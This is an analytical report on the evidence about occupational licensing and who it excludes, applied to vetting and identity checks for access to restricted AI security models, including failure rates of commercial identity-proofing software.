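Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where Americans ask for quotes from plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. Workers could upload proof of a licence, and the website displayed a badge once it had checked the proof. The check took a median of six days, and the delay did not depend on who the worker was. The researchers could compare a worker's chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared, when the only difference was what customers knew.

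The licence badge had no detectable effect on a worker's chance of being hired, although the test could not rule out an effect of about one percentage point. That chance rose by 2.8 percentage points after a worker's first review, on a website where 7% of bids led to a recorded hire. In a separate analysis of price, ratings and licence status, the badge was worth about as much as a $3 cut to a $200 quote, according to one of the more favourable estimates.

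Customers might ignore the licence badge because they assume that every worker has a licence. To check, Farronato and colleagues surveyed people who had bought home services in the past year and received 5,219 usable responses. Fewer than 1% mentioned licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a worker. About 61% knew that the person they hired had a licence, but half of this group found out only when signing the contract. Another question showed that 37% were unsure whether the law required a licence for the job. Even so, 53% supported licensing rules and only 16% opposed them, so some customers may trust the law to screen workers for them.

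To test whether the rules themselves improved service, the researchers scored how strict they were in each state and occupation, using fees, exams, minimum ages, education and experience. They applied the scores to 923,735 requests for work. The rules for pest controllers in Oregon, who had to be 18, pay $206 and pass two exams, were close to average. The rules for plumbers in Rhode Island were about one standard deviation stricter. Plumbers there had to be 22, pay $737, pass two exams, attend five hours of classes and have five years of experience.

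An increase in strictness of that size was associated with 3.9% higher quotes and 3.2% higher final prices. Each request also drew about 2.2% fewer quotes, though the statistical evidence for that decline was weak. Stricter rules did not increase five-star reviews, returning customers or the number of requests. The quality gain, v in the hypothetical market, appears to have been close to zero, at least as customers saw it.

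Some of the price difference may reflect differences between jobs that the researchers could not observe. They also warn that a review written a week after a repair won't mention a wire that overheats five years later, and that very rare disasters might not show up even in a large sample. In the published version, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. A licence may therefore help a newcomer with no reviews, even if it adds little to an established plumber's reputation.

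### Does the improvement cover the cost?

Reviews and prices show only some of the effects of licensing. Kleiner and Soltas tried to estimate the overall effect by inferring from workers' and customers' choices how much each group gained or lost.

A 15% rise in wages ought to attract people to an occupation. If fewer people choose it anyway, the extra pay must not be enough to make up for the training. For customers, the evidence is total spending on the occupation's services. If they can switch fairly easily to something else, they will spend less in total when a price rise exceeds the improvement in quality. Total spending fell here because employment dropped by more than wages and hours rose, although that estimate was imprecise.

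Kleiner and Soltas concluded that licensing destroyed about 12% of the surplus from the occupations they studied, with workers bearing 70% of the loss and customers 30%. Higher wages made up for about 60% of workers' training costs. Customers valued the improvement in quality at about 80% of what they paid in higher prices, so they probably lost overall, but the loss was small enough that it could have been zero.

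The estimated 12% loss depends on two figures that Kleiner and Soltas took from other research: how easily workers change occupation and how easily customers switch between services. Across the values they considered plausible, the estimated loss ranged from about 8% to 22%.

These results concern occupations that some states license and others don't. Opticians, for example, who fit glasses but can't diagnose eye disease, need a licence in 21 states. Within the sample, customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states licensed. Kleiner and Soltas extended that trend to occupations that every state licenses, and estimated that licensing them raises what customers will pay by about 50%, enough for the benefits to exceed the costs. That estimate extrapolates beyond their main data, but it doesn't support the argument that surgeons' licences should be abolished because opticians'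 licences do little good.

### When customers cannot judge quality

The usual economic defence of licensing is that customers can't tell good work from bad. Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) showed how quality can deteriorate in such a market and how a minimum standard can help.

Suppose half the electricians in a town are careful and half are careless. Customers value a careful job at $80 and a careless one at $20. They can't tell which they will get, so they offer no more than the average, $50. Careful electricians can earn $60 elsewhere, so they leave. Customers then realise that only careless electricians remain and cut their offer to $20. The careless electricians accept because a job costs them only $10, so each job creates $10 of surplus.

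Now suppose the state introduces an exam that only careful electricians can pass. Customers will pay up to $80 for work that costs $60 to provide, so each job creates $20 of surplus. If the number of jobs stays the same, the licence is worthwhile as long as it costs careful electricians less than $10 a job. Here the licence brings skilled people into the market, whereas licensing usually reduces entry. Customers who would have been content with a cheap, careless job are still worse off.

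Leland acknowledged that certification, which leaves uncertified people free to work, would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that hidden quality generally harms markets, but found that a minimum standard may or may not make society better off.

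The argument for licensing fits childbirth in the early twentieth century far better than it fits house painting. Few expectant mothers could have judged a midwife's training, and a bad choice could kill them. American states and municipalities introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses the differences in the laws' timing and details to estimate their effect. Requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health.

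Suppose that 700 women died in every 100,000 births. A reduction of 7–8% would save about 50 of them. Customer ratings would hardly change, because more than 99% of mothers would survive with or without the law. The midwife study could detect the difference because deaths are officially recorded. So the lack of better reviews for licensed plumbers is good evidence that licensing doesn't improve everyday service, but weak evidence that it doesn't prevent rare accidents.

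*Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2023) follows the babies into later life. Using US death records from 1979 to 2020, it associates birth under a midwifery licensing law with 2.5% lower cumulative mortality. The records omit anyone who died before 1979. States that licensed midwives early may also have improved other health services around the same time, so this result is less secure than the one for mothers. It does show that licensing may also benefit people who don't choose the practitioner, such as these babies.

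### What carries over to AI gates

The research on entry applies fairly directly to AI, because credential and vetting requirements also impose a burden before people can use a model. That burden matters most to people who would use the model only occasionally. A week of paperwork may be worthwhile for a full-time security tester who will use the model all year. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software may need it for one afternoon and decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

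The percentages do not apply directly to AI access. A licence can delay a career by a year, whereas Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Anthropic's small-firm route to Red Team Access is closer to occupational licensing. The upper tiers also have a limited number of seats, unlike the hypothetical market, which anyone willing to pay $10 a job could enter. Once the seats are filled, a qualified firm cannot get in by spending more on training.

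If restricting access to AI raises prices, it is more likely to raise the price of the security tests that approved firms sell than the price of the models themselves. Anthropic charges the same for its public and restricted models, so approved customers pay no premium for scarcity. But their competitors must use weaker tools, which may let approved firms charge more for their tests. The study of nurse practitioners is the closest parallel. The nurses already belonged to the profession, but the rules restricted what they could do on their own, and families paid more for check-ups.

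The largest difference between AI gates and licences is that AI gates aim to protect third parties rather than customers. Turning one applicant away does not make the model work better for those who are approved. For users, v is therefore roughly zero, so a gate that imposes any real burden will reduce use. We cannot judge whether the gate is worthwhile from that reduction alone.

In the electrician example, suppose that faulty repairs sometimes start fires that spread to the house next door, and that each repair by an unlicensed electrician causes neighbours an average of $10 in damage. With 100 jobs a month, the neighbours lose $1,000. If licensing reduces the damage to $3 a job and the number of jobs to 94, they lose $282, a saving of $718. Customers and electricians lose $582 of surplus, so the town gains $136. But if licensing reduces the damage only to $6 a job, the neighbours save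 $436 and the town loses $146. The price is $57 and the quantity is 94 in both cases, so studying the market for repairs wouldn't show whether the town gained or lost.

Kleiner and Soltas left effects on outsiders out of their main calculation. They estimated that licensing would change from a net loss to a net benefit only if outsiders gained about as much from each year of training as customers do. They thought this implausible for the occupations they studied, but acknowledged that there was little evidence either way. An incompetent barber seems very unlikely to hurt anyone outside the shop, but a person who uses an AI model to break into a widely used program could harm millions of people who have never heard of it. It would therefore be unreasonable to assume that effects on outsiders are small for AI.

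Even when the potential harm is large, a gate is justified only if it stops or deters the people who would cause that harm. Anderson and colleagues could count mothers' deaths under different laws. Doing the same for AI would mean counting successful attacks with and without a gate, which would be much harder because attackers rarely reveal which model they used.

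## Which groups do licensing rules keep out?

Licensing rules in the United States disproportionately exclude Hispanic and Black candidates, immigrants and people with little schooling. The evidence is strongest for exams and weakest for fees and criminal-record rules. Several studies also find that a licence helps members of these groups who get one, so the effect on a whole group is harder to establish than the effect on the people turned away.

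The latest figures on who holds a licence come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, a set of tables from the US government's household survey. They cover every month of 2025 except October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

| Workers in 2025 | Hold a licence | Median weekly pay, licensed | Median weekly pay, no licence or certificate |
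|---|---|---|---|
| White | 22.2% | $1,487 | $1,146 |
| Black | 20.5% | $1,170 | $936 |
| Asian | 18.5% | $1,741 | $1,528 |
| Hispanic (of any race) | 14.4% | $1,253 | $906 |

The pay columns cover only full-time employees. Licensing rates differ much more by education than by race. Among workers aged 25 and over, 7.0% of those without a high-school diploma held a licence, compared with 13.2% of those who stopped at high school and 41.4% of those with an advanced degree.

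These percentages don't prove that licensing kept anyone out. Licences are common in nursing, law and teaching and rare in shops and factories, so a group with fewer degrees would hold fewer licences even if every board treated all applicants the same way.

### Exams

An exam can exclude people by deterring them from taking it. *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2007) describes a candidate who could earn w as a teacher or a lower wage, a, in another job. The exam costs c in fees and study time, and the candidate passes with probability p. If the candidate doesn't mind risk, the exam is worth taking only when the expected wage gain, p(w − a), is at least c.

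Suppose teaching pays $1,000 more than the alternative and the exam costs $600. A candidate with an 83% chance of passing can expect $830 in extra pay on average, which is more than the fee, and applies. A candidate with a 57% chance can expect only $570, which is less than the fee, and stays away. People who dislike risk need an even better chance of passing to apply.

Angrist and Guryan then examined the effects of exams that US states introduced for teachers. They used four rounds of a national survey between 1987 and 2000, each covering nearly 5,000 school districts, and compared changes in states that adopted an exam with changes in states that did not. Laws requiring a test of basic skills reduced the Hispanic share of first-year teachers by about two percentage points, a large drop given that only 5% of new teachers were Hispanic at the end of the period. Among all teachers with less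 than four years' experience, the drop was about one point.

Teacher licensing exams had no detectable effect on the share of new teachers who were Black. Angrist and Guryan note that Hispanic candidates scored much lower on the main exam than white or Black candidates. They found no sign that the exams attracted better teachers, but they judged quality mostly by how selective a teacher's college was, a measure they admit is rough.

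In *Disparate Impacts of Teacher Certification Exams*, Deneault, Riehl and Zou (2026) followed everyone who took the exams in Texas, including people who never became teachers. On the first attempt, 83% of white candidates passed, compared with 57% of Black and Hispanic candidates. They measured the effect of failing by comparing people who scored just above the pass mark with people who scored just below it. These two groups should be almost equally able, so any later difference in their careers probably comes from passing or failing.

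White candidates who narrowly failed were 9 percentage points less likely to be working in a public school the following year, and Black and Hispanic candidates who narrowly failed were 15 points less likely. Most people who failed eventually passed, but narrowly failing still cost white candidates $7,800 in earnings over ten years and Black and Hispanic candidates $12,200.

Black and Hispanic candidates fail the exam more often than white candidates and lose more when they narrowly fail, so the two disparities compound. If everyone who failed lost as much as those who narrowly failed, the exam would cost the average Black or Hispanic candidate about $5,200 (43% of $12,200) and the average white candidate about $1,300 (17% of $7,800). These figures are rough because people who fail by a wide margin may lose more.

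Such a gap might be justified if the exam screened out poor teachers, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe how well a rejected candidate would have taught. Deneault and colleagues got around this by studying a 2010 reform in which Texas replaced its exam for teachers of the youngest children with one that also covered material for ages 10 to 12. First-attempt pass rates fell from 94% to 77% for white candidates and from 68% to 45% for Black and Hispanic candidates. If the harder exam had removed mainly weak teachers, those who passed it should have been noticeably better teachers than those who passed the easier one.

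Researchers compared an easier and a harder licensing exam for teachers, measuring teaching quality by how much pupils' test scores improved under each teacher. The range of quality was similar under both exams. Among candidates who would have passed the easier exam, Black and Hispanic candidates were 14.6 percentage points less likely to pass the harder one than white candidates who were equally good at teaching maths. The gap was 11.7 points when the comparison used English scores. The harder exam reduced the Black and Hispanic share of newly hired teachers by 1.9 points and had no significant effect on pupils' results.

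US courts have reached different conclusions about such exams. An exam that disproportionately harms one racial group, even unintentionally, may violate civil rights law unless differences in job performance justify it. Deneault and colleagues note that New York City recently paid settlements to minority teachers over its certification tests, while judges in California accepted an exam there as a valid measure of teaching performance.

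Some exams come before professional training begins. In *Teacher Testing Standards and the New Teacher Pipeline*, Law, Marks and Stern (2026) studied what happened when 21 states and Washington, DC, replaced one basic skills test with another in 2013–14 and adopted the same recommended pass marks. The change made entry much harder in some states than in others. On average, it cut graduations from teacher training by 9%. The new test therefore stopped some students who would otherwise have finished the course.

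Law graduates face similar disparities in the bar exam, which they must pass to practise. In the class of 2023, 84% of white graduates passed at the first attempt, compared with 74% of Asian, 71% of Hispanic and 58% of Black graduates, according to the legal-information site Enjuris. The rate for Black graduates was 61% in 2021 and 57% in 2022, according to ABA Journal's *First-time bar pass rate for Black candidates below 58%, ABA data shows*.

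Retakes close some of the gap. AccessLex Institute's *Ultimate Bar Passage by Race and Ethnicity, 2021* reports that 91% of white, 81% of Hispanic and 72% of Black graduates from that year passed within a year. O'Neal reports in *Bar Exam Results Are In* that about 92% of 2023 graduates overall passed within two years. As in Texas, many people who fail at first still enter the profession later, but they lose time and pay. The pass rates don't show whether those who never passed would have been bad lawyers.

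### Training time, fees and income

Training requirements are hardest on people who cannot afford to stop working. In *The Impact of State Licensing Regulations on Low-Skilled Immigrants*, Federman, Harrington and Krynski (2006) compared states with different licensing rules for manicuring, an occupation that attracted many Vietnamese immigrants. They found fewer Vietnamese manicurists in states that required more hours of training.

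As of 2022, New York required manicurists to pass two exams and complete 250 hours of education, or just over six full working weeks, according to *Licensing Requirements for Manicurists and Barbers* by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing. Full-time workers in personal care jobs without a licence or certificate earned a median of $743 a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone who gave up a job at that wage to train would lose about $4,600 before paying tuition. Evening classes would reduce the loss, but not for a parent who already works a second job at night.

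There is less direct evidence on fees. In the rules that Farronato and colleagues collected, Rhode Island charged plumbers $737. That is 97% of a week's pay for the median full-time worker with neither a high-school diploma nor a licence, and 38% for one with an advanced degree and no licence. The fee is a heavier burden on the poorer worker, but these figures don't show how many poorer workers it stops. That number is hard to estimate because researchers seldom see a fee change while everything else about a licence stays the same.

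The Texas results suggest that the exam fee may be a smaller burden than the earnings lost by failing. Each attempt at the teaching exam cost $116 in 2025, while narrowly failing cost the average candidate about $10,000 in lost earnings. Candidates had to wait 30 days before trying again and could retake the exam up to four times. Waiving the fee would help someone who can't afford $116, but it wouldn't make up for lower pay during the months before a second or third attempt.

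### Language

An English requirement can exclude competent workers when the job needs little English. Federman and colleagues found that Vietnamese manicurists were less common in states that required applicants to show proficiency in English. If the concern is that manicurists need to read warnings on chemicals, a state could translate the warnings or offer the exam in Vietnamese.

The UCLA Labor Center (2024) found that nail salon jobs in California did not require fluent English. California licenses manicurists too, yet about 35,700 Vietnamese manicurists entered the market between 1987 and 2002, slightly more than the state's entire manicurist workforce in 1987, according to Federman, Harrington and Krynski's companion study, *Vietnamese Manicurists* (2006). Immigrants can evidently enter a licensed occupation in large numbers when they can meet its requirements.

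### Citizenship and immigration status

Licensing reduces employment more among immigrants than among people born in the United States. In *Occupational licensing as a barrier to entry for immigrants*, Boesch, Lim and Nunn (2023) compared states and occupations with different licensing rates and estimated that licensing cuts foreign-born employment in an occupation by nearly 20% relative to native-born employment. If native-born employment fell from 100 to 90, for example, foreign-born employment would fall from 100 to about 72. Boesch and colleagues found similar effects for Asian and Black workers.

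The 20% figure combines every obstacle immigrants face, including exams, language, unfamiliar paperwork, foreign diplomas and legal status, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing only a state's citizenship rule.

*Occupational Licensing and Immigrants* (Cassidy and Dacass, 2021) found that immigrants hold licences less often than natives, even among people with similar characteristics. The paper had also considered the possibility that immigrants would hold them more often, since a licence might appeal to them by giving employers familiar evidence about someone whose foreign diploma they cannot judge. It notes that most earlier research concerned highly skilled immigrants, particularly doctors.

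Angrist and Guryan summarise work by the economists Kugler and Sauer on the relicensing of immigrant doctors in Israel. Doctors who obtained an Israeli licence went on to earn far more than those who did not, yet the evidence suggested that the licensed doctors had lower earning potential. One possible explanation is that the most capable doctors had good alternatives and were less willing to spend time requalifying.

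Licensing rules can exclude people by legal status in two ways. A rule that only citizens may hold a licence shuts out permanent residents, who can lawfully take almost any unlicensed job. A rule that applicants must have the right to work shuts out undocumented immigrants, of whom there were about 10.6 million in 2018, according to an estimate cited in *What Are the Effects of Allowing Undocumented Immigrants to Earn Occupational Licenses?* The paper calls licensing a "huge barrier" between these immigrants and better-paid jobs, but a licence alone would not give them the right to work. Some states have since dropped such licensing rules.

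### Criminal records

Many licensing laws bar people with certain convictions or let a board reject anyone it considers to be of bad character. In the United States, Black men are much more likely than white men to have a felony conviction, so a ban based on convictions excludes a larger share of Black men even if it doesn't mention race.

The number of applicants that licensing boards refuse understates how many people the rules exclude. People who know that the law bars them have no reason to apply, and a vague character test may deter others whom the board would have accepted. The best-known evidence on these rules is about the people who pass them, and it suggests that some Black workers benefit.

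### The case that licences help minorities

In a 2009 study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, the economists Law and Marks examined the decades around 1900, when American states began licensing many occupations at different times. They used census records to compare the shares of Black and female workers in states with and without licensing. The laws seldom reduced those shares and sometimes increased them, especially in occupations where customers struggled to judge a worker's quality.

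Klein, Powell and Vorotnikov disputed Law and Marks's conclusion in *Econ Journal Watch* in 2012, questioning both the data and the way the laws were classified. If a state's census sample contains only a few Black plumbers, the data may not show the effect of even a severe law, so failing to find harm is weak evidence that none occurred. And if some of the laws were really certification laws, gains under them would not be evidence in favour of licensing. Law and Marks published a reply defending their conclusion. Given the dispute, licensing may have harmed Black workers in particular occupations, but nobody can assume that every licensing law of the period drove them out.

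Redbird's *The New Closed Shop?* (2017) found something similar in modern data. She recorded licensing laws for about 300 occupations over 30 years and compared states that adopted them with states that did not. Licensing did not raise wages or reduce entry, and it appeared to widen entry for groups that had historically been shut out. Her explanation is that a licence creates a public route into an occupation. Anybody can look up the required school, exam and form, whereas without licensing a young person may need an uncle in the trade to get a first job.

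Redbird's finding contradicts the 29% fall in employment that Kleiner and Soltas estimated. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Redbird tracked changes in the law while Kleiner and Soltas counted licence holders. A new law that exempts people already in the job may take many years to have its full effect. Even if Kleiner and Soltas are right about total employment, Redbird's explanation could still apply to people without connections, who might gain from a published route into the occupation while it shrinks overall.

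In *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (2025), Blair and Chung argue that a licence works partly as a signal of something an employer can't see directly. Using a US household survey, they found smaller racial and gender pay gaps among licensed workers than among similar workers without licences. Black men gained more from a licence in occupations that excluded people with felony convictions. Blair and Chung argue that this is because some employers guess from a Black man's race whether he has a criminal record, and a licence that requires a clean record makes the guess unnecessary.

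### How a licence can both exclude and help

These findings are compatible because studies of exclusion count the people who don't get a licence, while studies of signalling compare pay among licence holders.

Suppose employers will pay $25 an hour for a worker without a conviction and $15 for one with a conviction, but they can't check records. In group A, 10% of workers have a conviction. In group B, 30% do. Employers pay everyone in a group the group's average value, so workers in A earn $24 and those in B earn $22. A worker in B without a conviction loses $3 an hour because of other people's convictions.

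The state then introduces a licence that people with convictions cannot get. Licensed workers in both groups earn $25, and the people excluded take other jobs at $12.

| Hypothetical hourly pay | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the licence | $24.00 | $22.00 | $2.00 |
| Licence holders, after | $25.00 | $25.00 | none |
| Excluded workers, after | $12.00 | $12.00 | none |
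| Everyone, after | $23.70 | $21.10 | $2.60 |

The pay gap would disappear among licence holders but grow by 60 cents when everyone is counted, because the licence excluded three times as many people from group B. Most people in group B would be better off, but the minority who lost their jobs would lose a great deal.

The result depends on what the excluded workers could earn elsewhere. If they could earn $20, the overall gap would shrink to $1. It also depends on what employers could find out if there were no licence. If employers could check records cheaply, honest workers in group B would already earn $25, and the licence would not benefit them.

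The government's pay figures give the signalling argument mixed support. Median Hispanic pay was 79% of median white pay among workers without a licence or certificate and 84% among licensed workers, a narrower gap, as Blair and Chung would predict. For Black workers, the percentage was lower among the licensed, at 79% compared with 82% among the unlicensed. It was slightly higher for licensed Black men than for unlicensed Black men (79% compared with 78%), but much lower for licensed Black women than for unlicensed Black women (80% compared with 90%). These comparisons don't allow for occupation or education, and the licensed workers in one group may include more surgeons and fewer nursing assistants than those in another. Blair and Chung did allow for such differences, so their result is better evidence, but the raw figures show that pay is still unequal among licensed workers.

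Deneault and colleagues add that neither Law and Marks's research on workforce composition nor Blair and Chung's research on pay gaps isolates the role of exams. A licence might help minority workers by certifying their ability, while its exam excludes people who would have done the job just as well. In that case, the state could keep the licence and change the exam.

### Which of these barriers have a counterpart in AI access?

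**Exams** affect AI access indirectly. Developers don't set exams themselves, but Anthropic's small-firm route to Red Team Access requires two testers with offensive security certificates, which people normally earn by passing an exam. A tester who doubts they would pass might decide not to pay for the course, like the candidate with a 57% chance in the teaching example.

No AI access programme requires a set period of study, so the training hours in licensing rules have no close equivalent. The most similar requirement is a minimum record, such as the rule that a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year. The firm can't shorten that year, but it can earn money during it.

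Licensing fees have a counterpart in the cost of paid AI plans and OpenAI's hardware keys. These costs are small compared with six weeks of lost wages, but they are not small for a student in a country where wages are a tenth of American wages.

The published requirements don't include a language rule, but applicants must describe their security work. A researcher who writes poor English may make legitimate work sound vague or suspicious. The research on manicurists can't show how often this happens, because passing an English test is a different obstacle from describing one's work on an application form.

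**Citizenship and immigration status** affect AI access mainly through a person's documents, location and employer. Anthropic's Defense Access requires individuals to show a government photo ID but doesn't mention a right to work. An undocumented immigrant with a valid passport might meet that requirement, while many licensing boards would turn them away. Other AI access rules are stricter than licensing. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 for biology to US organisations, which shut out foreign scientists who had never tried to enter the US.

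Organisations with Red Team Access must attest to background checks on their staff, so a tester with an old **criminal conviction** may lose access because of an employer's decision that Anthropic never sees. A cautious employer may treat a conviction for possessing cannabis the same way as one for breaking into computers, though only the second is relevant to the danger that worries developers.

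The signalling argument also applies to AI access, with the developer in the employer's place. Verification can help a person whom the developer would otherwise distrust because of a foreign address or an alarming choice of words. As with licences, it doesn't help people who can't get verified. A licence is also more widely useful, since a worker can show it to any employer in the state, while approval for Claude doesn't give a user access to OpenAI's Daybreak.

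Developers could check whether their rules exclude the wrong people much as the researchers in Texas did. Any members who lost access when OpenAI began to require hardware keys had already been using the models, so OpenAI could look at their past activity to see whether they had misused the models or had their accounts broken into more often than the members who stayed.

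## Who cannot pass an online identity check?

Some legitimate applicants fail an online identity check because they have no accepted document. Others have a genuine document, but the software rejects it or fails to match it to their face. In the United States, software errors are probably the larger problem. About 1% of adult citizens have no government photo ID, whereas the best of five commercial products in a US government study rejected about 10% of people with genuine ID.

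In an online identity check, which the industry calls identity proofing, the applicant photographs a document and takes a selfie. Software checks whether the document is real, whether the selfie shows a live person and whether the faces match. The company may also compare the applicant's details with other records. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI combines an ID check with "know-your-customer" checks, like those banks run, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

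### No accepted document

Most people without ID live in poorer countries. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021. Over half are children whose births nobody registered. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about one adult in five has no ID. In Niger, the gap in ID ownership between men and women is 20 percentage points.

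In an earlier edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, adults without ID in low-income countries most often gave these reasons for not having it: the paperwork required (46%), the distance to a registration point (44%) and the cost (40%). Around a third of people without ID also had difficulty using financial services, so many of them could not pay for an AI subscription even if the developer dropped its identity check.

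For *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (2024), Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer surveyed 2,386 adult US citizens in autumn 2023. They estimated that nearly 21 million adult citizens, or just under 9%, had no current driver's licence, including 2.6 million who had no government photo ID of any kind.

| Adult US citizens | No licence | No licence with current name and address |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 28% |
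| Hispanic | 15% | 27% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 13% | 21% |
| White | 5% | 18% |
| Income under $30,000 | 23% | 39% |
| Income over $100,000 | not given | 9% |
| Aged 18–24 | not given | 41% |
| Aged over 65 | not given | 11% |
| With a disability | 20% | 29% |
| Without a disability | 6% | 19% |

Among citizens aged 18 to 29, 30% of Black people and 5% of white people had no licence. Someone without a licence can pass an identity check with a passport, but has no other document to use if the software rejects it.

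People with valid documents can still be excluded if the checking software can't process those documents or the developer doesn't offer the programme where they live. OpenAI's Daybreak, for example, is unavailable in some regions. Separate rules exclude people because of their nationality, even if the software can read their passports. Minors fail OpenAI's check because it correctly shows their age.

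### A document that the software rejects

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial identity-checking software in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. In the 2025 round, it tested seven products on forgeries and on genuine IDs from Maryland and California. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one product rejected only 0.6% of the genuine documents, while another rejected more than 97%. Four of the seven rejected more genuine documents than DHS considered acceptable.

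One product rejected almost every genuine document but still accepted more than 10% of the forgeries. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and accepted 13.8% of forgeries. A developer that chose the first product would exclude nearly all its legitimate applicants for at most a small gain in security.

An earlier DHS test used 1,000 real and 1,000 fake state IDs. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the results depended on which state issued the card and which phone took the picture. Error rates could differ even more for foreign documents, but neither test included any.

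### The selfie

Before comparing faces, the software checks that the camera is recording a live person and not a photograph or a video. Active systems ask the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive systems only analyse the image. In the earlier round, DHS tested six active and 15 passive systems with 660 people.

The median active system, which makes people perform movements, accepted 85% of genuine people, and the worst accepted 41%. Error rates for active systems were 9% among people aged 18 to 45 and 20% among those aged 46 and over. The median passive system made no errors with genuine people, though the worst accepted only 62%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, so a system can be secure without requiring movements. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* also describes wide differences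 between products in the newer round.

Instructions to move or keep still can exclude disabled people. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) warns that in online age checks, which use similar camera steps, some people cannot hold a steady pose or align their face with the camera, and that software may fail more often on people with facial paralysis, atypical features or assistive devices. Disabled Americans are also less likely to have a licence, so some face obstacles at both the document and selfie steps.

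### Face matching has improved

Early face-recognition software often worked better for some groups than for others. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which some algorithms performed worse on women, darker-skinned women and the youngest people, though the affected group varied by algorithm. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's shared login service, found "disproportionately high" false rejection rates for African Americans in major commercial products, according to FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has 'disproportionately high' false rejection rates*.

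In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST researcher Grother (2026) describes "broad durable gains" since then. In one example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor images, ageing over many years, children's faces and injuries. He also warns that organisations may still be using old algorithms.

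DHS's newer test of 16 products that match selfies to ID photographs involved 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten products met the minimum standards. Most products rarely failed to extract the face from the ID in any demographic group, though a couple failed more often with some groups. Three products failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Paravision, one of the leading companies, reported a failure rate below 0.08%.

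The best products can therefore match nearly everyone, at least in that test. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that volunteers came to a test facility and used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. An applicant using a cheap phone with a scratched lens may do worse.

Poor photography can also affect some groups more than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that weak lighting can underexpose dark skin and strong lighting can overexpose fair skin. A camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person can also cause a mismatch. NIST's 2019 demographic study tested algorithms on 18.27 million photographs from government databases, so it did not test selfies taken in poor light.

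Impostors often resemble their victims, so developers may feel pressure to require a closer match, which would wrongly reject more genuine users. In the newer DHS test, the median product wrongly matched pairs of people with similar demographics about 11 times as often as randomly chosen pairs.

### Complete checks on people's own phones

The DHS tests examined each step separately, whereas the GSA study tested the whole process from photographing the ID to matching the face. The 3,991 people who completed the study between August 2023 and April 2024 used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each of five commercial products. Fatima and colleagues gave the products animal names to hide the companies behind them.

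| Product | Genuine people rejected | Groups outside the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

The researchers repeatedly resampled the participants to estimate how far a group's rejection rate might differ from the average by chance. For Dingo, the expected range was 10.3% to 21.3%. The rejection rate was above this range for Black participants and for participants who placed their skin in the four darkest shades of a ten-shade scale.

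Fatima and colleagues call a product equitable if every group's rejection rate falls within the expected range, even if the rates differ. Badger's range was 6.4% to 22.2%, so it could have rejected one group three times as often as another and still passed the test. The darkest-skinned group had only 576 participants, and small groups widen the range. Three products besides Dingo had rejection rates close to the upper limit for that group. The study therefore gives good evidence of a racial gap in one product, but doesn't rule out smaller gaps in the others.

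The final failure rate among real applicants could be higher than these figures because the results omit people who abandoned the study, some of whom had technical trouble. It could also be lower, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to try again with a better picture. Security professionals may also have newer phones and more patience with software than the general public. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) described the results as preliminary. In *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA said it planned to examine which step rejected the most people and whether people with newer phones did better.

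A smaller trial had much better results. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* found a rejection rate of 0.7% for the selfie and face match, with no significant differences between demographic groups. But the trial had only 148 volunteers, so 0.7% is about one person, and it could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups.

### Records that don't match

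Details on a genuine document may differ from those in a database or on the application form. Rothschild and colleagues estimated that 28.6 million Americans had a current licence with an outdated name, address or both. For 96% of them, only the address was outdated, which leaves about a million with an outdated name.

Women are more likely to have documents and accounts in different names because they more often change their names when they marry or divorce, as the Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity if the SAVE America Act* points out. A researcher might have a passport in her married name, an AI account in her maiden name and a bank card in either.

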